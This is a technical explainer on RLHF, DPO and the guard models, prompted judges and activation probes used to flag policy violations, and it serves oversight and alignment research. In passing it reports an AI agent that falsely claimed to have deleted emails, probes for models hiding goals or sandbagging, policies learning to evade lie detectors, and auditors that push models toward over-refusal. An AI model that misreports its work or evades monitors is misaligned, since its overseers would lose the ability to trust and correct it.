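# Using audit models, reward models and preference optimisation together in RLHF

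## The models and training steps involved

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word of a text, but a model that does this well may still invent facts, ignore instructions or write abuse. In RLHF, people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce answers that the second predicts people will prefer.

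Developers can add another model that checks whether, or how badly, an answer breaks a stated standard, such as a ban on unsafe medical advice. This report calls it an audit model, or auditor, but the term isn't standard, and researchers also use names such as guard model, grader, cost model, monitor and detector. A flag is an auditor's verdict that an answer violates the standard. It affects the model that wrote the answer only if it is used in training, and where it can be used depends on how the training works.

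### Imitation, comparison and the reward model

Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy", a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action. A language model's actions are tokens, the word-pieces it writes one after another. RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the policy learns to imitate example answers. Contractors wrote the examples for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose three-stage training process became the usual reference point, and its SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

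*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) observes that the imitation objective does not distinguish between a made-up fact and a harmless choice of synonym. Good examples are also hard to write. Telling a good answer from a bad one is easier, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core reason why comparisons work so well. A comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. These labels are relative, so both answers may be wrong.

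A reward model turns such pairs into a score for any single answer. Developers often build it from the SFT model, adding a layer that outputs one number. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

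The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the rule gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference between the scores matters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and no particular score marks the point where answers become acceptable.

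Training fits the scores to the pairs by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer ("w" for winner), y_l the rejected one, and E an average over the dataset. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry rule assigns to the rater's choice, averaged over all pairs. A pair has a loss of 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below, so the pairs that the model orders wrongly have the most influence on its training. Ouyang and colleagues got more pairs from each labelling task by asking contractors to rank between four and nine answers at once; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

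The rule is a rough modelling assumption. A single score makes sense if people have stable preferences that one number can represent. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and mix helpfulness, honesty, tone and length. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

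### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the next stage the policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where π_θ is the policy and π_ref a reference model, normally the SFT model from which the policy started. In words: make the average score of the policy's own answers as high as possible, less a charge of β times the distance that the policy has moved from the reference. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the policy's answers, the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is than the reference to write them. Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely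 as the reference to write a certain answer. The natural logarithm of ten is 2.3, so at β = 0.1 this KL penalty takes 0.23 off the answer's reward.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs similar to the text that the reward model saw in training. The reward model's scores are less reliable on text unlike its training data, which can lead to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality falls. The right strength for the penalty is less settled. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set its weight at 0.001 and suspected that they did not need it.

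Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in all of these early projects, raises the probability of sampled answers that score above a baseline. The baseline comes from a value function, a separate network that predicts the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces this network by sampling several answers to the same prompt from the policy and using their average score as the baseline. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the baseline is 2, so GRPO makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and does not push the middle two in either direction.

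In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the answer rather than from a learned model. For instance, the program may compare a mathematical result with the known one or run unit tests on code.

### Direct preference optimisation

A PPO run of this kind needs the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value function, and the policy has to keep generating text throughout. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids most of this. It trains the policy on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model, by minimising

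$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the reward model's loss with the score r replaced by s, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing the answer to the reference's. Minimising the loss makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' values of s, so it can also fall while both answers become less likely.

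At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then at β = 0.1 the loss drops only to 0.63. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference before a pair has little effect on training. The update also gives more weight to pairs that the policy's implied scores rank in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

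In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty have the same optimal policy. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. Those models are small and the tasks fairly easy by present standards.

### Whose answers the policy learns from

Training is on-policy when it uses answers produced by the current policy, and off-policy when the answers come from another source or an earlier version of the policy. For example, a customer-service model might habitually promise refunds that it cannot authorise. If its developers sample pairs of answers from the current version, ask raters to compare them and train on the results, some pairs will contain refund promises, so the training will directly affect the habit. Training instead on a public dataset of comparisons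 between other companies' models may make the policy more polite without stopping it from promising refunds.

PPO and GRPO sample new answers from the policy during training. DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset, whose answers become less typical of the policy as the policy changes. Lambert explains that, for preference data, "on-policy" often means only that the answers come from the current family of models. He considers such data particularly important for RLHF but concedes that the case for it is not well documented. Projects have mixed their sources. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from SFT models and some from PPO models, while Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers updated models roughly every week and retrained on the resulting data.

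### How the method developed

By 2017, researchers were using human comparisons as a reward for simulated robots and Atari games. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues first showed convincingly that the approach worked on a language task. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Human judges preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. Part of the advantage came from length, because the feedback-trained models had learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the preference for them by about 5 points.

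In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the varied prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted. It used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO, and labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made harmlessness a separate training goal. In one set of conversations, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. In another, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer. The two goals conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained mainly for one did much worse than chance on the other, although training on a mixture of the data worked for both.

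Human labels were the expensive part of RLHF. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used them only for helpfulness and took the harmlessness signal from an AI model. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes the general form, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a second language model writes the preference labels used to train the reward model. These labels are cheaper but may be noisier, as *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) notes. DPO was introduced in 2023 and soon had variants, including Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which accepts single answers marked good or bad. GRPO and RLVR followed from 2024, mostly for mathematics and code.

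### How an auditor differs from a reward model

When a model supplies the feedback, the question developers give it matters a good deal. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes two different judge prompts. One has the model say whether a single response is harmful, yes or no. The other has it choose which of two answers to a Reddit question readers would upvote. The first is an auditor's task because it checks one output against a standard. The second produces comparisons, and a reward model trained on comparisons ranks outputs by preference.

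Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. Answer A is warm and detailed but gives twice the safe limit. Answer B is curt and correct. A reward model might well score A at 2 and B at 1, predicting that 73% of raters would choose A. An auditor with a standard on medical dosing should flag A and pass B. If both answers gave the dangerous dose, the reward model would still rank one above the other, but the auditor should flag both.

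Bai and colleagues found a real case of this kind, in which their reward models strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections to a plain admission of ignorance. This was a harsher test than ordinary use, because Anthropic researchers had written the wrong answer and the reward models had trained on model-written text. Reward scores do carry some information about violations. On a separate set of dialogues with harm labels, the same team's models scored the harmful replies clearly lower. But the scores only rank replies, so somebody still has to decide how low a score must be to count as a violation.

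A cost model combines features of the two designs. Developers train it much like a reward model, except that it scores harm, and they set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

An auditor's true positive rate is the share of violations that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. False positives during training can push the policy into over-refusal, which means declining requests that it should have answered. An auditor that checks only for harm will rarely flag these refusals, because they seldom contain any.

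### Where the verdict can go

Developers can use an audit verdict in the preference labels, the reward model's training, the reward during reinforcement learning, or a check outside training.

The simplest way to use an audit flag is to label a preference pair. The flag on the paracetamol answer makes A the rejected answer and B the chosen one, whatever a human rater might have thought of their tone. Developers can then use the pair to train a reward model or run DPO without changing the loss. They already do something similar with automatic checks. Lambert describes pairs in which a correct mathematical solution is the chosen answer and an incorrect one is the rejected answer.

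If raters preferred A but the audit model flagged it, developers can also keep that preference and record the violation as a separate training signal. They can train a cost model on the audit verdicts alongside a reward model for helpfulness, or change the reward model's loss so that flagged pairs count differently. Unlike a chosen-or-rejected label alone, this distinguishes an answer that lost because it was dull from one that lost because it was dangerous.

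During reinforcement learning, the auditor can check each answer as the policy produces it and subtract a penalty from the reward model's score if it flags the answer. With a penalty of 3, answer A falls from 2 to −1 while B stays at 1, so the policy learns to favour B. The auditor now has to run on every sampled answer instead of once over a dataset. Its errors also matter more, because the policy earns reward for any violation the auditor misses.

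The remaining option is to keep the auditor's verdicts out of training and use them only to check the result, for example by counting flags on the policy's answers at regular intervals. Bai and colleagues tested this principle with reward models. They split their comparison data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised policies against only one of the two. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the held-out model did, which is a sign of overoptimisation. Bai and colleagues caution that the two models may fail in the same ways. Two auditors with the same base model or the same training labels also carry that risk.

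## Choosing an audit model and measuring its errors

Training on an audit model's flags also means training on its mistakes. The kinds of mistakes it makes depend largely on its input. Guard models and prompted judges take text as input. So do Safe RLHF's cost model and OpenAI's rule graders, but they produce scores for use in a reward. Probes take the policy's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes each token.

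### Guard models

A guard model is a classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe under a fixed taxonomy, a list of banned categories such as violence or self-harm. When it checks an answer, it normally reads the user's prompt as well. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) explains that most guards learn from labelled examples to output a single verdict word. According to *TRACE* (2026), training sets have grown from 13,997 examples for the first Llama Guard in 2023 to 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard in 2025 and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard in 2026.

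A guard runs separately from the policy, so it adds processing time for every answer. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) timed several guards on one A100 GPU. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took about 0.4 seconds for a short text and handled 19 texts a second in batches of 16. At that rate, 8,000 answers take about seven minutes. That hardly matters for labelling a dataset once, but the time accumulates in reinforcement learning, where new answers need scoring throughout training. GLiGuard, which has 0.3 billion parameters and scores all its labels in one pass instead of generating text, handled 253 texts a second.

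Guards tend to miss violations that fall outside their taxonomy. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to live rent-free in an abandoned ski lodge without anyone noticing. One test set files this under criminal planning, but ShieldGemma-9B marked the request as safe because it had been trained only on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. The paper's own guard, also called RSafe, reasons about whatever policy the user supplies. Supplying the taxonomy of an unfamiliar test set raised its F1, a measure that combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, from 0.77 to 0.82. According to *TRACE*, the Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard families do not support custom categories, while YuFeng-XGuard does. A company that wants to flag unauthorised refund promises would need a guard that supports custom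 categories, or a judge.

### Prompted judges

A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the standard and the output in its prompt and returns a verdict. It needs no training for the task, and developers can change the standard by editing the prompt. They can also give it information beyond the conversation, such as a log of an agent's actions. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash to determine whether AI agents had misled their users about everyday tasks. The judge first extracted claims and evidence from the log, then decided whether the evidence contradicted the agent's report. Each case got three votes, and disagreements went to review. In one case, an agent reported deleting all the eligible emails, but the log showed no deletions. A judge that read only the report would have had no reason to flag it.

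Judges are usually the most expensive auditors, because every vote is a full run of a large model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a comparably capable model to check every interaction could double serving costs. Judges also leave some cases undecided. In AgentDecept, 85% to 99% of cases received a decisive verdict, depending on the agent. Dropping the undecided cases from training would probably bias the data towards easy ones.

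A judge's accuracy depends heavily on its prompt as well as on the model. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.46 on a set of answers where WildGuard, a trained guard model, scored 0.93. But a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.84 on the same answers without extra training, using only a prompt that listed the policies and asked it to reason first. GPT-4o is now old, so its score is weak evidence about current judges.

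An auditor that sees only the text cannot detect some violations. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, although one of them has it. The lie and the honest denial can be identical word for word.

### Activation probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

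$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where h is the list of activations at one layer of the network, w a list of learned weights, b a learned constant and σ the logistic function. Developers then average over the tokens of the answer, or take the highest value.

The usual method for training a probe to detect deception comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it step by step. Researchers place the same factual statement after two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction came first. Because the statement is the same in both cases, its wording can't help the probe tell them apart. The researchers also leave out the last five tokens of the statement, so that the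 probe cannot rely on whether the completed statement is true.

Probes need very little extra compute because the policy already computes the activations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier. However, developers need access to the network's internals to use a probe. If another company's model wrote the answer, they can run the text through an open model, as Zhang and colleagues did, but the probe then reads the open model's activations, not those of the model that wrote the answer.

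Probes become less reliable when inputs differ from their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 14% of short requests and 99% of requests buried in very long prompts, because averaging dilutes the signal from the few relevant tokens. A version that used the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the buried requests but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Deception probes often wrongly flag fiction and role-play.

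Developers can combine a probe with a language-model judge by using the probe for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to the judge. When Kramár and colleagues passed 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

### Accuracy of current auditors

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, so a guard scores well only if both are high. Zaratiana and colleagues compared guards on model answers from four test sets, with these F1 scores in per cent:

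| Guard model | Parameters | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 12 billion | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (2025) | 7 billion | 71.1 | 63.3 | 79.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (2025) | 8 billion | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 |
| GLiGuard (2026) | 0.3 billion | 91.0 | 84.5 | 81.1 | 74.3 |

HarmBench tests resistance to adversarial attacks, SafeRLHF and BeaverTails contain answers labelled for harm, and XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. No guard model scores highest on all four, and a model's size does not reliably predict its accuracy.

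Scores on tests with the same name may not be comparable. Lek and colleagues report 87.6 for Llama Guard 4 on SafeRLHF, about twice the figure in the table, but they kept only prompts with both a safe and an unsafe answer. On BeaverTails and XSTest, where they used the released test sets, their figures for Llama Guard 4 are close to those above. Their own LLaDA-Guard (2026) scored 82.2 on BeaverTails and 92.8 on XSTest.

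F1 also doesn't show whether a guard mostly misses harmful answers or flags harmless ones. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 and 4 caught only 54% and 53% of harmful answers across its test sets. Other guards are more prone to false alarms. On harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito", Lek and colleagues found that WildGuard flagged 23%, Qwen3Guard-8B 20% and Llama Guard 4 only 7%. They tested prompts rather than answers, but if guards also flagged harmless answers this way, they would push the policy towards over-refusal.

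Studies of probes usually report AUROC, the probability that the auditor scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen acceptable output. Guessing gives 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported more than 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on evaluations. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and averaged 0.689 over ten datasets. Their probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 on one part of MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Probes trained on a portion of each test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations evidently contained information that the general method did not extract.

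More varied training data seems to help. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes, which combine information across tokens and layers, on 163,016 varied transcripts. On the hidden-goal denials, their probe detected 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest answers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data for the easier task of spotting conversations where mistakes could do serious harm. That performance is comparable to that of medium-sized language model monitors.

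### Setting the threshold

Most auditors can produce a score, and developers choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. To do this, they label a sample of outputs by hand and run the auditor on it. Suppose the sample has 1,000 acceptable outputs and the developers can tolerate a false positive rate of 2%. They rank the acceptable outputs by score and set the threshold just below the top 20. The share of labelled violations that score above the threshold estimates the true positive rate. Developers should check both estimates on a second sample, because a threshold tends to perform better on the sample used to choose it than on others.

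The usual default threshold of 0.5 can be badly wrong. On SafeRLHF, Lek and colleagues found that ShieldGemma 2B ranked answers well, scoring 0.91 on a measure that averages precision over all thresholds, but its F1 at 0.5 was only 0.26.

Developers can also give each type of error a weight and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks and 2 to the false alarm rate on innocent security questions that resemble attacks. Those weights suit a product whose users are almost all innocent. Developers labelling training data may reasonably accept more false alarms, especially if somebody will review the flags.

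A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold. The probe for false reports in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught all 37 false reports in the test at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 21 at 2% and 7 at 1%. These figures are rough because there were so few cases, and a 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 37 runs from about 9% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues also set the false positive rate per turn but counted catches per complete task, and their tasks averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a false positive rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn tasks.

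A few hundred examples cannot establish a very low false positive rate, because the estimate depends on only a handful of errors. If an auditor flags 3 of 300 acceptable outputs, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. If it flags none of the 300, the 95% upper limit is still about 1%. The upper limit is about 3/n when none of n acceptable outputs is flagged, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 acceptable outputs with no false alarms.

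### How the violation rate affects precision

Suppose the policy produces 8,000 outputs and the auditor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. The value of its flags depends on how common violations are:

| | 5% are violations | 1% are violations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations | 400 | 80 |
| Violations caught | 360 | 72 |
| Acceptable outputs | 7,600 | 7,920 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged | 152 | 158 |
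| Total flags | 512 | 230 |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 30% | 69% |

The auditor has the same error rates in both columns. Violations are rarer in the second column, but the number of acceptable outputs has barely changed, so most flags are false alarms. To bring the share of false alarms back to 30%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.4%, and a sample of a few hundred outputs is too small to confirm a rate that low.

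Successful training moves the policy from the first column towards the second. Flags that were good enough at the start may therefore be mostly wrong later, even if the auditor's error rates stay the same. The 512 flags are few enough for people or a stronger judge to recheck, which can remove false alarms but will not recover the 40 violations that the auditor missed.

Published F1 scores are misleading for the same reason. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 55% of the labelled answers in the larger release of its dataset are unsafe. At that rate this auditor would have an F1 of 0.94, but its F1 would be 0.79 if 5% of outputs were violations and 0.46 if 1% were. Developers should look for the true and false positive rates and use them to work out the precision for their own policy.

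### Checks before using the flags

An auditor's overall accuracy can hide a category in which it catches nothing. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a linear probe at the default threshold of 0.5. It caught 99% of lies in a game where the model had to convince someone of something false, but none of the lies in which the model denied having hazardous knowledge. The probe must also have flagged well over a tenth of the honest answers in the game, because its AUROC there was only 0.84. Each category that matters therefore needs its own labelled violations and acceptable outputs.

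**Accuracy on the current policy's outputs.** The answers in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, a weak model from 2023, and a modern policy's violations may look quite different. A change of data can lower a guard's accuracy substantially. The guard in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) scored an F1 of 87.5 on prompts from the dataset it was trained on, but 79.0 and 70.0 on two others.

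Developers should label a sample from the current policy that includes unflagged outputs, since misses can only be found there. When violations are rare, finding misses this way takes many labels. In the 5% example, 40 of the 7,488 unflagged outputs are violations, so a random sample of 300 of them would contain one or two. Labelling extra outputs just below the threshold finds more misses for the same effort, but the error estimate must then be corrected for the oversampling. A smaller random sample is still needed to find violations that the auditor scored as clearly safe. Probes need retesting most often, because training changes the activations they read, and a policy trained against a lie detector may learn to evade it.

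People disagree about what counts as a violation. In the BeaverTails project, crowdworkers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, while random labels in the same proportions would agree 51% of the time. Two experts should therefore label the same outputs before anyone compares the audit model with either of them. If the experts often disagree, the written standard probably needs work.

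The source of the reference labels is also worth checking. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the Gemini judge's labels, so the probe's AUROC of 0.979 measures agreement with that judge, including any mistakes the judge made.

The best test of whether an audit model relies on surface wording uses matched pairs in which only an irrelevant feature changes. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe answers and attached each one first to a harmless prompt and then to a harmful one. A guard model that judges the answer should return the same verdict both times. With the harmful prompts, however, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard, compared with 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The rates for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate templates for judging prompts and answers, hardly changed. An auditor with this fault would penalise the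 policy for responding safely to a dangerous request. Zaratiana and colleagues address one form of the problem by automatically marking as safe any answer the model recognises as a refusal.

Lek and colleagues also measured false alarms on harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks. The guard model Granite's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% on prompts with one such word to 10.6% on prompts with three. Developers can test the opposite case by rewriting known violations in milder language while keeping the harmful content. If the audit model stops flagging them, a policy trained on its flags could learn to change its wording and keep the violation.

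## Turning audit verdicts into preference pairs

An auditor flags single answers, but reward models and DPO learn from comparisons. To train on the flags, developers have to set each flagged answer against an acceptable answer to the same prompt:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Run the auditor on every answer.
3. Pair an unflagged answer (chosen) with a flagged one (rejected).
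4. Keep only pairs whose two answers are similar in length and helpfulness.

Two samples per prompt are rarely enough to get both a violation and an acceptable answer. If 5% of the policy's answers to a prompt are violations, the chance of getting both is 9.5% with two samples and 34% with eight. If only 1% are violations, the chance with eight samples is 8%. More samples also produce more false alarms. With a false positive rate of 2% and independent errors, the auditor will flag at least one of eight acceptable answers 15% of the time. Because most flags can be wrong when violations are rare, a person or a stronger judge should recheck flagged answers before they are used in pairs.

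The matching step is needed because a preference label does not record why an answer won. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

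Here π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so an answer twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones becomes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely relative to an answer equally common in both. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but DPO still reinforces any difference between the chosen and rejected answers, not just the absence of a violation. If the chosen answers are also shorter or more apologetic, DPO will reinforce that too.

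Developers can check the whole dataset for such shortcuts. The longer answer should be the chosen one in about half the pairs. Developers can also train a simple classifier to predict the chosen answer from length, formatting and opening words. If it is right much more than half the time, the policy can learn the same shortcut.

### One prompt with eight samples

Suppose the policy answers customers of an online shop, and the standard forbids promising refunds that only staff can approve. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back today. The auditor scores eight answers for violation on a scale from 0 to 1, and a separate rater scores their helpfulness out of 10.

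| Answer | Audit score | Helpfulness | Words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: promises a refund today | 0.96 | 7 | 92 |
| B: opens a refund request and explains who approves it | 0.04 | 8 | 96 |
| C: refuses to discuss refunds | 0.01 | 2 | 11 |
| D: apologises at length and promises a refund by Friday | 0.91 | 6 | 148 |
| E: explains the claims procedure and asks for a photo | 0.07 | 6 | 141 |
| F: expects that the refund "should go through today" | 0.55 | 7 | 88 |
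| G: gives a link to the refund rules | 0.03 | 4 | 35 |
| H: guarantees a refund and adds a voucher | 0.98 | 8 | 101 |

The threshold is 0.5, but the developers send answers scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 to a person, so they set F aside. That leaves three flagged answers (A, D and H) and four unflagged ones, which could form twelve pairs. The developers require the two answers in a pair to have helpfulness scores within 1 point of each other and lengths within 10%. Three pairs qualify: B over A, B over H, and E over D. To stop one prompt from dominating the dataset, they use each answer at most once. They keep B over H, whose helpfulness scores are equal, and E over D.

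Answer C passes the audit but makes a poor chosen answer. If the developers paired it with H, the policy could lower its loss by writing 11-word refusals.

If the auditor flags all eight answers, developers shouldn't choose the one with the lowest audit score, because training would then make a violation more likely. HH-RLHF, the public dataset of comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, has harmful answers marked as preferred. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues labelled about 4,200 of the answers that crowdworkers had chosen as the less harmful of two. They judged 43.7% harmful, 44.5% harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful reply, and 11.8% acceptable. Only one researcher labelled each answer, so these shares are uncertain.

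When the auditor flags every sampled answer to a prompt, developers can sample again with the standard written into the prompt, then remove that instruction from the finished pair. If this fails, they can revise a flagged answer or ask an expert to write one. If the question is obviously innocent, they should check the auditor for errors first.

If the auditor flags none of the eight answers, the prompt gives no preference pair about the violation. A difference between audit scores of 0.03 and 0.07 is probably noise, so ranking answers by it would add random labels. The developers can skip the prompt or use it for an ordinary helpfulness comparison. They should still read a sample of these unflagged answers for violations that the auditor missed.

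### Where the chosen answer comes from

The chosen answer can be another sample from the policy, a revision of the flagged answer, or an expert's answer. Its quality matters more than the rejected answer's, at least for general ability. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five answers per prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on pairs of these answers. They tested its general conversation with the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2. When they always rejected the worst answer, choosing the best answer instead of the second-worst raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When they always chose the best answer, rejecting the worst instead of the second-best raised it only from 33.6 to 36.5.

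In another comparison, they kept the chosen answers identical and widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, which added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Matching on helpfulness narrows this gap, so it probably lowers scores only slightly. It also makes sense to start from the most helpful unflagged answer and look for a flagged one to match it. However, these experiments measured general ability and did not test whether a violation became rarer.

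**Another sample** from the policy is the cheapest source of a chosen answer. Both answers then come from the same policy, so they tend to share its style, but the chosen answer can be no better than what the policy already writes. Pan and colleagues prove, for an idealised policy, that DPO does not raise the probability of a good answer that never appears in the comparisons. A real network uses the same weights for all its answers, so some improvement can carry over to answers outside the comparisons, but developers should not count on it.

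*Constitutional AI* made revision well known in 2022. The model answered a provocative prompt, criticised its answer against a written principle, and rewrote the answer to remove the fault. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the revised answers. The later preference stage compared pairs of new samples rather than revisions with originals.

Later methods use the revision as the chosen answer in the pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2025) use what they call contrastive revisions, in which a stronger model makes small improvements to a weaker model's answer. According to Pan and colleagues, Dong and colleagues (2024) used a separate "response improver" to polish the policy's answers.

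Lightly revising an answer produces a pair that is almost matched already. In the shop example, an editor could take answer H and replace the guarantee with an offer to open a refund request. Any text before the first edit has the same probability in both answers, so it cancels out of the DPO loss. But if the editing model adds the same cautious sentence to every answer, the policy will learn to add it too. The auditor also has to check the revision, which may still contain the violation, and somebody should check that it still answers the question.

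**An expert's answer** is worth paying for when neither the policy nor an editing model can produce an acceptable one, as may happen with medical dosing. The expert's writing will usually differ from the policy's in many ways besides the violation, so these pairs are hard to match.

DPO may also add little beyond SFT here. Pan and colleagues show mathematically that, when the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy, DPO with a small β behaves almost like SFT on the chosen answers. In their experiments, DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and further SFT scored 35.8. On a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. A team with a few hundred expert answers could reasonably start with SFT.

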